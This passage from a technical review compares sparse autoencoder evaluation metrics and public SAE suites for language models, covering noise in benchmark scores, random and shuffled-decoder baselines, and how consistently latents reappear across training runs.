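Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the data, in which features were rarer, more common or more variable in strength. The correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC was 0.30, −0.10 and 0.90. Chanin treats this range as another sign that the test is unreliable, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few for even a rank correlation of 0.90 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation for sparse probing also fell to 0.00 on one variant, which Chanin attributes to an unusual relationship between MCC and L0 in the data. It is hard to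 justify allowing such an explanation for one metric but not the other, so the variants provide little evidence about the reliability of either metric.

A more general concern is circularity. The audit evaluates SAEBench using data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who argue that the data is realistic partly because it reproduces SAEBench results, such as the strong performance of Matryoshka SAEs despite their worse reconstruction.

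Rankings on the data also depend on how the SAEs were trained. Matryoshka had the best MCC in *SynthSAEBench*, but it did worst of the four designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which used different training settings and a related measure of how well directions match. Matryoshka scored 0.38 there, while TopK did best, with 0.83 at a $k$ of 100. Known features make it possible to score an SAE correctly, but a ranking of designs from one set of training choices may not hold for another.

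### Shuffled and random SAEs

A simpler check is to break an SAE deliberately and see which scores drop. Chanin took the 16k-wide Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder directions. Each latent still fires on the same text, but it adds another latent's direction to the reconstruction. A latent for French text would still detect French, but strengthening that latent might push the model towards writing about baseball.

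Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights and a threshold chosen to give almost the same L0. To save time, these runs used fewer tasks and latents than usual, so the scores are comparable only with one another:

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench probing, $k$ = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, $k$ = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
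| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder of any SAE leaves its probing and interpretability scores unchanged, because those tests are defined using only the latents' activations. A high score on either test shows that a latent is a good detector but provides no evidence that its decoder direction is right. People who plan to steer a model need a test that uses the decoder.

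The shuffled SAE scored far below 0.5 on RAVEL, which is roughly what an edit that does nothing scores. This is probably because its reconstructions are so bad that the model also gets the unrelated questions wrong. The low score therefore does not necessarily show that RAVEL is sensitive to subtle errors in the decoder. MSE or delta loss would have revealed the same fault immediately, with much less compute.

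The random SAE did worse than the original on all six tests, but not always by much. If guessing scores 0.5 on SAEBench probing, the random SAE's advantage over guessing was about two thirds of the original's. Among thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept. The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 that a judge would get on SAEBench's test by always answering "no". An SAE's score is easier to interpret alongside the score of a random SAE, which requires no training.

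### Comparison with partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues propose a harder comparison. Heap and colleagues had trained ordinary SAEs on random language models, while Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real models but kept part of each SAE random. They used three versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at random values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder stays random, which largely fixes when each latent fires, and the decoder learns to make the best of it.
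- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions can change, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The last version came from an observation about normal training. After 5% of the training steps, most of a JumpReLU SAE's decoder directions had moved little from their initial values, but the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training.

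They trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens at two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with three seeds each. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, $k$ = 1 | Probing, $k$ = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
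| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues found that the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability and the fully trained one 0.90. The test was balanced, so a useless description would score about 0.5. They conclude that their baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" on interpretability, probing and editing.

That conclusion is too strong because it relies on the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. The frozen decoder did well on probing but badly on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across all the layers and designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing at $k$ = 1 and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. There were only three seeds per SAE, so the remaining comparisons do not show that the scores are equal.

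Some of the ties on RAVEL are also uninformative. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. An edit that does nothing would score about the same, so this tie does not show that the baselines can match an SAE that succeeds at the task.

The shuffled decoder helps explain the closest results. Probing and interpretability depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder of a frozen-decoder SAE can still learn. An SAE could therefore score well on these two tests by learning real concepts, even if its decoder directions are wrong. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for these tests, and it did worse. Its probing score at $k$ = 1 was 0.08 lower than the trained SAE's, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. RAVEL also depends on the decoder, and the frozen decoder lowered that score by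 0.17. At this layer, each test's score fell when a part of the SAE that the test uses was random.

The soft-frozen result is harder to dismiss, but its decoder is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a vanishingly small probability, below $10^{-315}$, that any latent could reach a given feature's direction. That calculation concerns exact alignment. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have this cosine with a feature perpendicular to that starting point:

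$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. When they required a cosine of at least 0.95 with the starting direction, a latent could reach only about 0.31 with such a feature, but the RAVEL score was still 0.68. A good RAVEL score therefore does not require accurate decoder directions, and it is weak evidence that any single latent has the right one. RAVEL's mask can select many latents at once, and together they may make an edit that none of them could make alone.

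Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines on the same data, use several seeds and report the gap on each metric. This advice is more practical for developers than for people who download SAEs, because each SAE in the study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

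Random comparisons are also useful for measuring whether two training runs find the same latents, because matching each latent with the most similar one in another SAE produces some similarity by chance. With 16,384 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activation space, the best match typically has a cosine of about 0.09, several times that of a random pair. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares SAEs with this kind of baseline and shows that reconstruction can appear to converge before separate runs learn similar latents. In some short runs where this happened, the similarity between decoders from different seeds was within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement in when latents fire and what they do improved more slowly.

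### Gaps in the audit

The audit covers three model families, but only when measuring noise between runs. All the training results come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and each SAE in the first set of four was trained only once. Chanin acknowledges that the metrics may behave differently on other models. This matters for the newer suites because their models are often much larger and their concepts may be easier or harder to separate.

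The evidence for the metrics Chanin recommends also varies. Sparse probing passed the test against known features, but the tasks in that test were artificial. No one can check in the same way whether the 113 tasks in sae-probes represent the concepts a language model uses. RAVEL and automated interpretability have not been tested against known features. Chanin recommends them because their scores have low noise and improve with training, but a metric could meet both criteria while measuring the wrong thing.

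Chanin left out absorption and unlearning, so this work gives no estimate of their noise. Chanin excluded unlearning because it needs chat models, while the other tests use base models. The unlearning score may be unstable, because one more wrong answer on an unrelated question can disqualify the best setting. In the invented example from the section on editing, losing that setting would lower the share of biology questions that the model fails from 29% to 18%, so a difference of 0.11 between two SAEs could depend on a single question.

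## Comparing the released suites with one another

When SAEs from two public suites score differently, any difference between the suites could be the cause. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained for SAEBench largely avoid this problem.

### Seven designs trained on the same data

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 SAEs in the SAEBench set. Karvonen and colleagues trained them all on the same text in the same order, aiming for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Designs that rely on a sparsity penalty sometimes missed these targets, so comparing whole curves is safer than comparing single SAEs.

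The main results are for the 65k-wide SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

| Test | Matryoshka at typical L0 values | Effect of raising L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated | Improves |
| Absorption | Best | Improves |
| RAVEL | Best | Improves |
| Sparse probing | Best or close to it | Often best at middle values |
| Spurious correlation removal | Best | Often best at middle values |
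| Targeted probe perturbation | Best | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | No lead reported | Often worsens |
| Unlearning | No lead reported | No trend reported |

Matryoshka SAEs beat the other designs by 30% to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. Their lead often disappears at an L0 above 200, and it may be small or absent in narrower SAEs. It also holds on fewer tests than the table suggests. Chanin's audit found both classifier-editing tests unreliable, and Karvonen and colleagues call the sparse probing result "best" in their paper but only "near best" in their online summary. The strongest evidence for Matryoshka SAEs therefore comes from absorption and RAVEL.

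ReLU SAEs did worst on loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and both classifier-editing tests. They were competitive on unlearning, and the widest ones with a high L0 did best on sparse probing with a single latent. The other designs were often hard to tell apart, and their ranking changed from test to test. P-anneal, for example, consistently beat Gated on absorption but lost to it on loss recovered.

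Even a controlled comparison depends on how well each design was trained. In the beta version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than the newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their ReLU training, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. The researchers think the earlier result came from many dead latents. The absorption test also changed between the two versions, so some of the reversal may come from the test. The beta test counted a latent only if it pointed sufficiently along the probe's direction and supplied at least 40% of the activation's projection onto it. The published defaults have neither requirement.

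ReLU SAEs also do best on consistency across training runs, which SAEBench doesn't measure. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan trained five SAE designs on eight language models and checked whether each SAE's 50 most important latents reappeared in another training run. In every model, 95% to 100% of these latents reappeared for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, while the share for TopK SAEs ranged from 5.5% to 90%. Someone who wants to publish findings about individual latents might reasonably give this consistency more weight than a small difference in reconstruction.

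No single L0 was best on every test, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. A user with one clear purpose can do better by raising or lowering L0 to suit it.

### Width and layer

Karvonen and colleagues also compared widths of 4k, 16k and 65k. Wider SAEs of every design generally reconstructed better and had higher interpretability scores. Absorption got worse with width, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Spurious correlation removal also got worse for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs.

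That last result could be due to the number of latents removed, since zeroing 20 latents changes a smaller share of a wider SAE. To check, Karvonen and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 500. Most designs still did worse at 65k than at 16k, so they suspect that splitting or absorption spreads each concept over more latents. They describe Matryoshka as the only design that improves with width on this kind of test, but in the caption to their plot they report that ReLU improves too, from a much lower starting point.

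All the SAEs in this set were trained on the same amount of data, which may put the wider ones at a disadvantage because they have more latents to train. Gemma Scope's widest SAEs were trained on four times as much data as its narrowest. Its "width series" has SAEs with 16k to 1 million latents at three layers of each model: 5, 12 and 19 in Gemma 2 2B, and 9, 20 and 31 in Gemma 2 9B. These layers are about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model.

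Karvonen and colleagues found that, in both models, wider SAEs did better on loss recovered and interpretability but worse on absorption, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Longer training may explain some of the extra absorption in the widest SAEs, because they also found that absorption increases during training. It cannot be the whole explanation, since absorption also rose with width in the SAEBench set, where training was equal.

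The choice of layer sometimes mattered more than the choice of SAE. At the last layer tested in each model, unlearning scores were close to zero at every width, as Farrell and colleagues had also found. A user who tested only layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B might conclude that Gemma Scope is useless for unlearning, although its SAEs for earlier layers do better. Sparse probing scores, by contrast, were higher at later layers. Wider SAEs were always worse at probing at layer 5, while the results at later layers were mixed.

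Trends from one suite do not always carry over to another. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report that greater width and higher L0 improved reconstruction on Gemma 3 1B but did not significantly affect interpretability. These SAEs use Matryoshka training, and the interpretability test differed from SAEBench's. Either could explain why the trends differ.

### Two Gemma Scope SAEs side by side

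Chanin's audit includes the data for a direct comparison of public SAEs. Two of the four SAEs in its noise test, with 16k and 65k latents, are from Gemma Scope and cover layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The smallest reliable gap in this table comes from the formula in the previous section for five runs per SAE, using the standard deviations of both SAEs:

| Score | 16k | 65k | Gap | Smallest reliable gap | Better SAE |
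|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k$ = 1 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 0.001 | Neither |
| sae-probes, $k$ = 5 | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 16k |
| SAEBench probing, $k$ = 1 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 16k |
| SAEBench probing, $k$ = 5 | 0.871 | 0.852 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 16k |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 65k |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 65k |
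| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.012 | 16k |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 65k |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.019 | Neither |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.055 | 0.012 | 16k |

Eight of the ten gaps exceed the noise, and each SAE leads on some of them. The narrower one is better at representing labelled concepts with a few latents. The wider one has latents that are easier to describe, and it is slightly better at swapping single facts. On spurious correlation removal, the narrower SAE scores better when 10 latents are zeroed and the wider one when 500 are, which is another reason not to rely on that test.

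With one run per SAE instead of an average of five, the gap of 0.034 on SAEBench probing would have fallen just short of the limit of 0.035. The gaps on sae-probes at $k$ = 5 and on spurious correlation removal with 500 latents would also have been too small to count.

A reliable gap can still be unimportant. A judge that always answers "no" scores about 0.71 on the interpretability test. The 16k SAE covers 37% of the distance from that score to a perfect one, and the 65k SAE covers 44%.

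These gaps also cannot be attributed to width alone, because the two SAEs may differ in L0. Chanin gives a mean L0 of 124.7 for the 16k SAE but no figure for the 65k one. The two 16k SAEs that Delisle and Tan measured at this layer had lower L0s (42 and 82), so Chanin may have used a different SAE or calculated L0 differently.

If the 65k SAE has the lower L0, that could explain part of its lead on interpretability, which tends to be higher when fewer latents are active. Its lead on RAVEL would then be more impressive, because RAVEL scores generally rise with L0. Anyone repeating this comparison should measure both L0 values on the same text before looking at the other scores.

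### Adding Llama Scope and GPT-2 small

Chanin's other two SAEs each have 32k latents. One is from *Llama Scope*, for layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the other is for layer 6 of GPT-2 small. All four are for the residual stream near the middle of their model:

| Score | Gemma Scope 16k | Gemma Scope 65k | Llama Scope 32k | GPT-2 small 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench probing, $k$ = 1 | 0.756 | 0.722 | **0.782** | 0.700 |
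| SAEBench probing, $k$ = 5 | **0.871** | 0.852 | 0.869 | 0.822 |
| sae-probes, $k$ = 1 | **0.763** | **0.763** | 0.742 | 0.690 |
| sae-probes, $k$ = 5 | **0.806** | 0.800 | 0.785 | 0.724 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.860 | **0.868** |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | **0.287** | 0.174 | 0.121 | 0.128 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.696 | **0.706** | not available | not available |

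At $k$ = 1, Llama Scope ranks first on SAEBench's own probing test but behind both Gemma SAEs on sae-probes. It leads the 16k Gemma SAE by 0.026 on the first test and trails it by 0.021 on the second. Both gaps are at least four times the smallest reliable gap, so noise cannot explain the reversal. The two tests use different tasks and train their classifiers differently, and the ranking depends on these choices.

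The GPT-2 SAE comes last on both probing tests but first on interpretability, where its lead over Llama Scope also exceeds the noise. It is probably not the best of the four SAEs overall. GPT-2 small is much smaller than the other models and may represent simpler concepts, which are easier to describe.

The same problem affects most tests. A probing score, for example, depends on both how clearly the language model represents the concept and how well the SAE isolates it. If Llama-3.1-8B distinguishes programming languages more sharply than Gemma 2 2B does, its SAE can score higher on that task without being a better SAE. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they designed most of their metrics for comparing SAEs on the same model.

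The language model an SAE is trained on can have a large effect on its scores. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs in the same way for GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. The GPT-2 SAEs left the least variance unexplained, but only 5.5% of their 50 most important latents reappeared in another training run, compared with 56% for Llama and 80.5% for Gemma.

L0 also complicates the comparison. Chanin does not report it for the Llama or GPT-2 SAE, but Delisle and Tan measured an L0 of 32 for a *Llama Scope* SAE from the middle of the model. If Chanin's Llama SAE is similar, it uses about a quarter as many latents per token as the 16k Gemma SAE.

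Some tests cannot be run on all the models. SAEBench's version of RAVEL has names and prompts hard-coded for Gemma 2 2B, so Chanin could not apply it to the other two models. Even on Gemma, Chanin had to patch the test because it crashed with a recent version of the Transformers library. The unlearning and absorption tests also require knowledge that some models lack.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the settings may not match. Chanin's results for the 16k Gemma SAE agree well with those Karvonen and colleagues published, differing by less than 0.01 on sparse probing and interpretability. But when Chanin used fewer tasks and latents to save time, the same SAE's spurious correlation removal score fell from 0.287 to 0.208. Its sae-probes score at $k$ = 5 rose from 0.806 to 0.881, although Chanin lists no change to that test. The rise is more than three times the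 gap between this SAE and Llama Scope.

### Several SAEs for one model

A user rarely has to choose between a Gemma SAE and a Llama SAE, because the SAE has to match the language model under study. Users more often choose among several SAEs for the same model. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) reports an early comparison of such SAEs.

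"Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small" compares four public SAEs: OpenAI's TopK SAE, a standard ReLU SAE by Joseph Bloom, and two from the research group Apollo. Apollo trained both to preserve the language model's predictions, and the second also to preserve the activations in later layers. The task was an early adaptation of RAVEL to SAEs, and SAEBench later adopted the paper's method of choosing latents with a trained mask.

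GPT-2 small answers few factual questions correctly, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only the cities for which the model gave the right country and continent. They also removed cities with names longer than one token, which left 40. Pairing these cities gave 1,600 swaps for each attribute, and 20% of the swaps were used for testing. Each swap was meant to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse.

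They ran the same test on the plain entries of the activation vector, which they call neurons, and on directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS). The table gives disentanglement scores out of 100, with the country edit first and the continent edit second:

| Units swapped | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 |
| Entries of the activation | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 |
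| OpenAI SAE | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 |
| Apollo SAE, predictions only | 54 / 52 | 44 / 39 |
| Apollo SAE, predictions and later layers | 59 / 57 | 44 / 40 |

Only the OpenAI SAE matched the plain entries. Its lead of one or two points at layer 1 is weak evidence of a real difference, since there were only about 320 test swaps per attribute. DAS did much better, so the model stores the two facts in separable directions that none of the SAEs found.

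Poor reconstruction explains part of the difference between the SAEs. Chaudhary and Geiger also replaced the activations with each SAE's reconstruction, without swapping anything, and checked whether the model could still recall the facts. At layer 1, it retained 95% of them with the OpenAI SAE but only about half with Bloom's. An SAE that loses half of the facts will do badly on this test even if its latents separate country and continent perfectly.

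The figures for the second Apollo SAE at layer 1 are doubtful. With that SAE, the model kept almost none of its knowledge, yet it output the intended country 86% of the time after the country swap, which should not happen if the reconstruction destroys the facts.

The ranking was clear in this study because the language model, layer and task were the same for all four SAEs. It still doesn't show which design is best, since the SAEs also differed in training data and L0. Gemma Scope and the SAEBench set are both available for Gemma 2 2B, but comparing them doesn't show which design is better either. Karvonen and colleagues call the comparison "not apples to apples", because the training text, amount of training and context length all differ. The SAEBench SAEs may also have an advantage on the interpretability test because it uses text from the Pile, which they were trained on.

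### Suites without SAEBench scores

EleutherAI's SAEs and Gemma Scope 2 appear to have no published SAEBench results. Karvonen and colleagues' public results cover the first Gemma Scope and their own SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report reconstruction, firing frequencies and results from their own interpretability test, but not absorption, probing or RAVEL. Users therefore cannot tell from published scores whether Gemma Scope 2's Matryoshka training brings the benefits that Karvonen and colleagues found on Gemma 2 2B.

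The most useful missing comparison for EleutherAI's suite is with *Llama Scope*. Both suites have SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream at layer 29 and its MLP outputs at layers 23 and 29. Running sae-probes and the interpretability test on these pairs would show users of that model which suite does better at each site.

### What a fairer comparison needs

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) shows a good way to compare a new SAE with public ones. It pairs each of its SAEs with the Gemma Scope SAE that has the nearest L0. It also uses two versions of each SAEBench TopK SAE, the final one and a checkpoint after about 30 million tokens, which is close to the 28.7 million its own SAEs were trained on. It runs the probes on the raw activations as a reference.

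Matching the amount of training matters less for some scores than for others. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their metrics reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), SAEs trained on 50 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.765 on sae-probes at $k$ = 1 in one configuration. Chanin's result for the two Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on billions of tokens, was 0.763. The 2026 paper rescaled the activations before training, so the comparison is not exact, but SAEs with very different amounts of training can get similar probing scores.

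When comparing SAEs across models, it would help to match relative depth as well as L0. Layer 12 is near the middle of Gemma 2 2B but is the last layer of GPT-2 small if counting starts at one. Gemma Scope 2 suits such comparisons because it has SAEs at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth of five models, with the same widths and target L0 values. For one combination of width and L0, it also includes SAEs trained with different random seeds, so users can check whether a gap between models is larger than the gap between training runs.

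The remaining problem is that some models represent the tested concepts more clearly than others. Probing scores can be adjusted for this by comparing them with probes on the same model's raw activations:

$$\text{relative score} = \frac{A_{SAE} - A_{entries}}{A_{full} - A_{entries}}$$

Here $A_{SAE}$ is the accuracy of a probe on the best $k$ latents, $A_{entries}$ is the accuracy with the best $k$ entries of the raw activation, and $A_{full}$ is the accuracy with all the entries. A score of 0 means a probe on $k$ latents is only as accurate as one on $k$ raw entries, and a score of 1 means it is as accurate as one on the whole activation.

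In an invented example, an SAE for model A has an accuracy of 0.78, and an SAE for model B has 0.74:

| | Best raw entries | SAE latents | Whole activation | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Model A's SAE has higher accuracy, but model B's closes more of the gap between raw entries and the whole activation. Chanin's four SAEs cannot be compared this way yet because Chanin reports no raw-activation scores for any of the three models, although Karvonen and colleagues give 0.65 for the best raw entries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

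## What the metrics do not measure

Even in a carefully matched comparison, SAEBench's eight metrics do not directly measure whether another training run would have produced the same latents, which concepts the SAE has missed, or whether it works on text unlike its training data. Someone who plans to study individual latents needs to know all three. The metrics also do not show whether an SAE with better scores is more useful in a real investigation.

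### Do other training runs find the same latents?

If an SAE's latents corresponded one-to-one to the language model's features, retraining the SAE with a new random seed would change only the latents' numbering. Latent 12 in one SAE might be latent 9,051 in another, so researchers have to match the latents before comparing them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. They run it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared only if both runs give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Three invented latents show how strict this is:

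| Latent in the first SAE | Partner by encoder (cosine) | Partner by decoder (cosine) | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 (0.91) | 310 (0.94) | Yes |
| B | 77 (0.66) | 77 (0.82) | No, one cosine is too low |
| C | 518 (0.75) | 42 (0.71) | No, the partners differ |

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32k latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131k latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, on average about 35% of each SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

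Latents without a match in another SAE can still be easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a balanced detection test. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with an alignment of only 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words, and its description scored 0.56. Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had higher scores on average, but a good description does not show that a latent would reappear in another SAE.

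The overlap rose with longer training and fell when the SAEs had more latents or a higher $k$. Greater width therefore made individual latents less reproducible, even though it usually improves reconstruction and interpretability scores.

#### An average instead of a threshold

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose a measure without a cutoff. It is the mean correlation coefficient from the tests on artificial data, with a second SAE in place of the known features:

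$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lvert \cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}) \rvert$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. A score of 1 means the two sets of directions are identical, apart from order and sign. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M scored about 0.80, while random directions in a space of that size would score roughly 0.15.

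The average hides large differences between common and rare latents:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine with the match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Song and colleagues also had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the drop suggests that latents matched with a moderate cosine often have different meanings.

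The two studies differ on which designs are most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK ones on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent of seven designs. Song and colleagues used the setting with the highest PW-MCC for each design, and their ReLU SAEs had many rare latents that lowered the average. Delisle and Tan's results also favoured ReLU, though only for the 50 most important latents. Most of the evidence favours ReLU, but the ranking depends on which latents are included.

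Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK SAEs. Suppose two of them perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of activations, and within each SAE different combinations of $k$ active latents always give different reconstructions. Their decoder directions must then be the same up to order and scale. However, the set in the theorem contains this many activations:

$$k\binom{M}{k}^2$$

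With 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 50, that is more than $2^{970}$. No real SAE reconstructs perfectly. The theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle but does not explain the 0.80.

A low score also doesn't prove that the latents are wrong. On artificial data with 80 features, SAEs with 160 latents recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77, because several latents could match the same feature well and different runs learned different ones. Latents can be wrong even when the score is high, because the loss rewards absorption whatever the seed, so two runs could learn the same flawed "starts with S" latent.

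#### Similar scores, different latents

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. These are SAEBench scores for one ReLU SAE with 16k latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Training activations | Loss recovered | Automated interpretability | Probing, $k$ = 1 | RAVEL |
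|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.993 | 0.703 | 0.756 | 0.657 |
| 25 million | 0.995 | 0.704 | 0.787 | 0.653 |
| 50 million | 0.995 | 0.715 | 0.797 | 0.656 |
| 500 million | 0.995 | 0.712 | 0.805 | 0.641 |

Only the probing score improved by more than the noise Chanin measured for these tests, and the RAVEL score was lowest for the SAE trained on the most data. The latents changed much more than the scores did. By Paulo and Belrose's definition, ReLU SAEs shared 28% of their latents with the reference after training on 5 million activations and 47% after 50 million. For BatchTopK SAEs, the share rose from 2% to 29%.

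For 67% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner, but the cosines were too low. The 2% therefore does not mean that this SAE had learned something unrelated. In the ReLU SAEs, one weakly aligned latent fired on the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner fired on mathematical formatting in general.

These runs differ in their data rather than their seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same weights. With different seeds, the overlap would probably have been even lower.

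Some of the instability may be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and fall into groups that span the same directions in every run. For example, language models seem to arrange the months of the year in a circle. Two SAEs could each cover the plane of that circle with a pair of directions, but at different angles, so the plane would be reproducible even though no single latent was.

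#### Checking a public SAE

Users of the first Gemma Scope cannot check its latents against a second seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the suite was initialized with the same seed. A match between latents in neighbouring layers is therefore not independent confirmation, since it may be partly due to the shared seed.

Gemma Scope 2 is better in this respect because it includes SAEs trained with extra seeds, though only for one combination of width and L0. Someone who finds an interesting latent in one of these SAEs can look for it in the others before basing an argument on it. The result may not carry over to other widths, because the overlap between seeds depends heavily on width.

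*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds along with reconstruction error. It also advises researchers to present an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition, because others may reconstruct the activations equally well.

### What the SAE leaves out

The tests with labelled concepts examine very few latents. At $k$ = 5, each probing task uses at most five, so the number of tasks limits how much of an SAE the test can cover:

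| Test | Latents examined, at most | Share of a 65k SAE | Share of a 1M SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench probing, 35 tasks | 175 | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| Absorption, main latents for 26 letters | 260 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| sae-probes, 113 tasks | 565 | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Automated interpretability | 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The interpretability test uses a random sample of 1,000 latents, so their average score is a fair estimate for the other live latents. The other tests use latents chosen because they fit a concept someone had already labelled, so an SAE could do well on all 113 probing tasks and still have no useful latents for chemistry or contract law.

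Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with ten groups of features, some much more common than others, and with far fewer latents than features. The number of latents that an SAE devoted to group $i$ roughly followed this formula, where $p_i$ is how often the group occurs:

$$D_i = M\,\frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}}$$

A group that occurs ten times as often therefore gets about 25 times as many latents. The exponent may differ for real text, but a concept's share of the latents can be much smaller than its share of the data.

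#### The structure of the error

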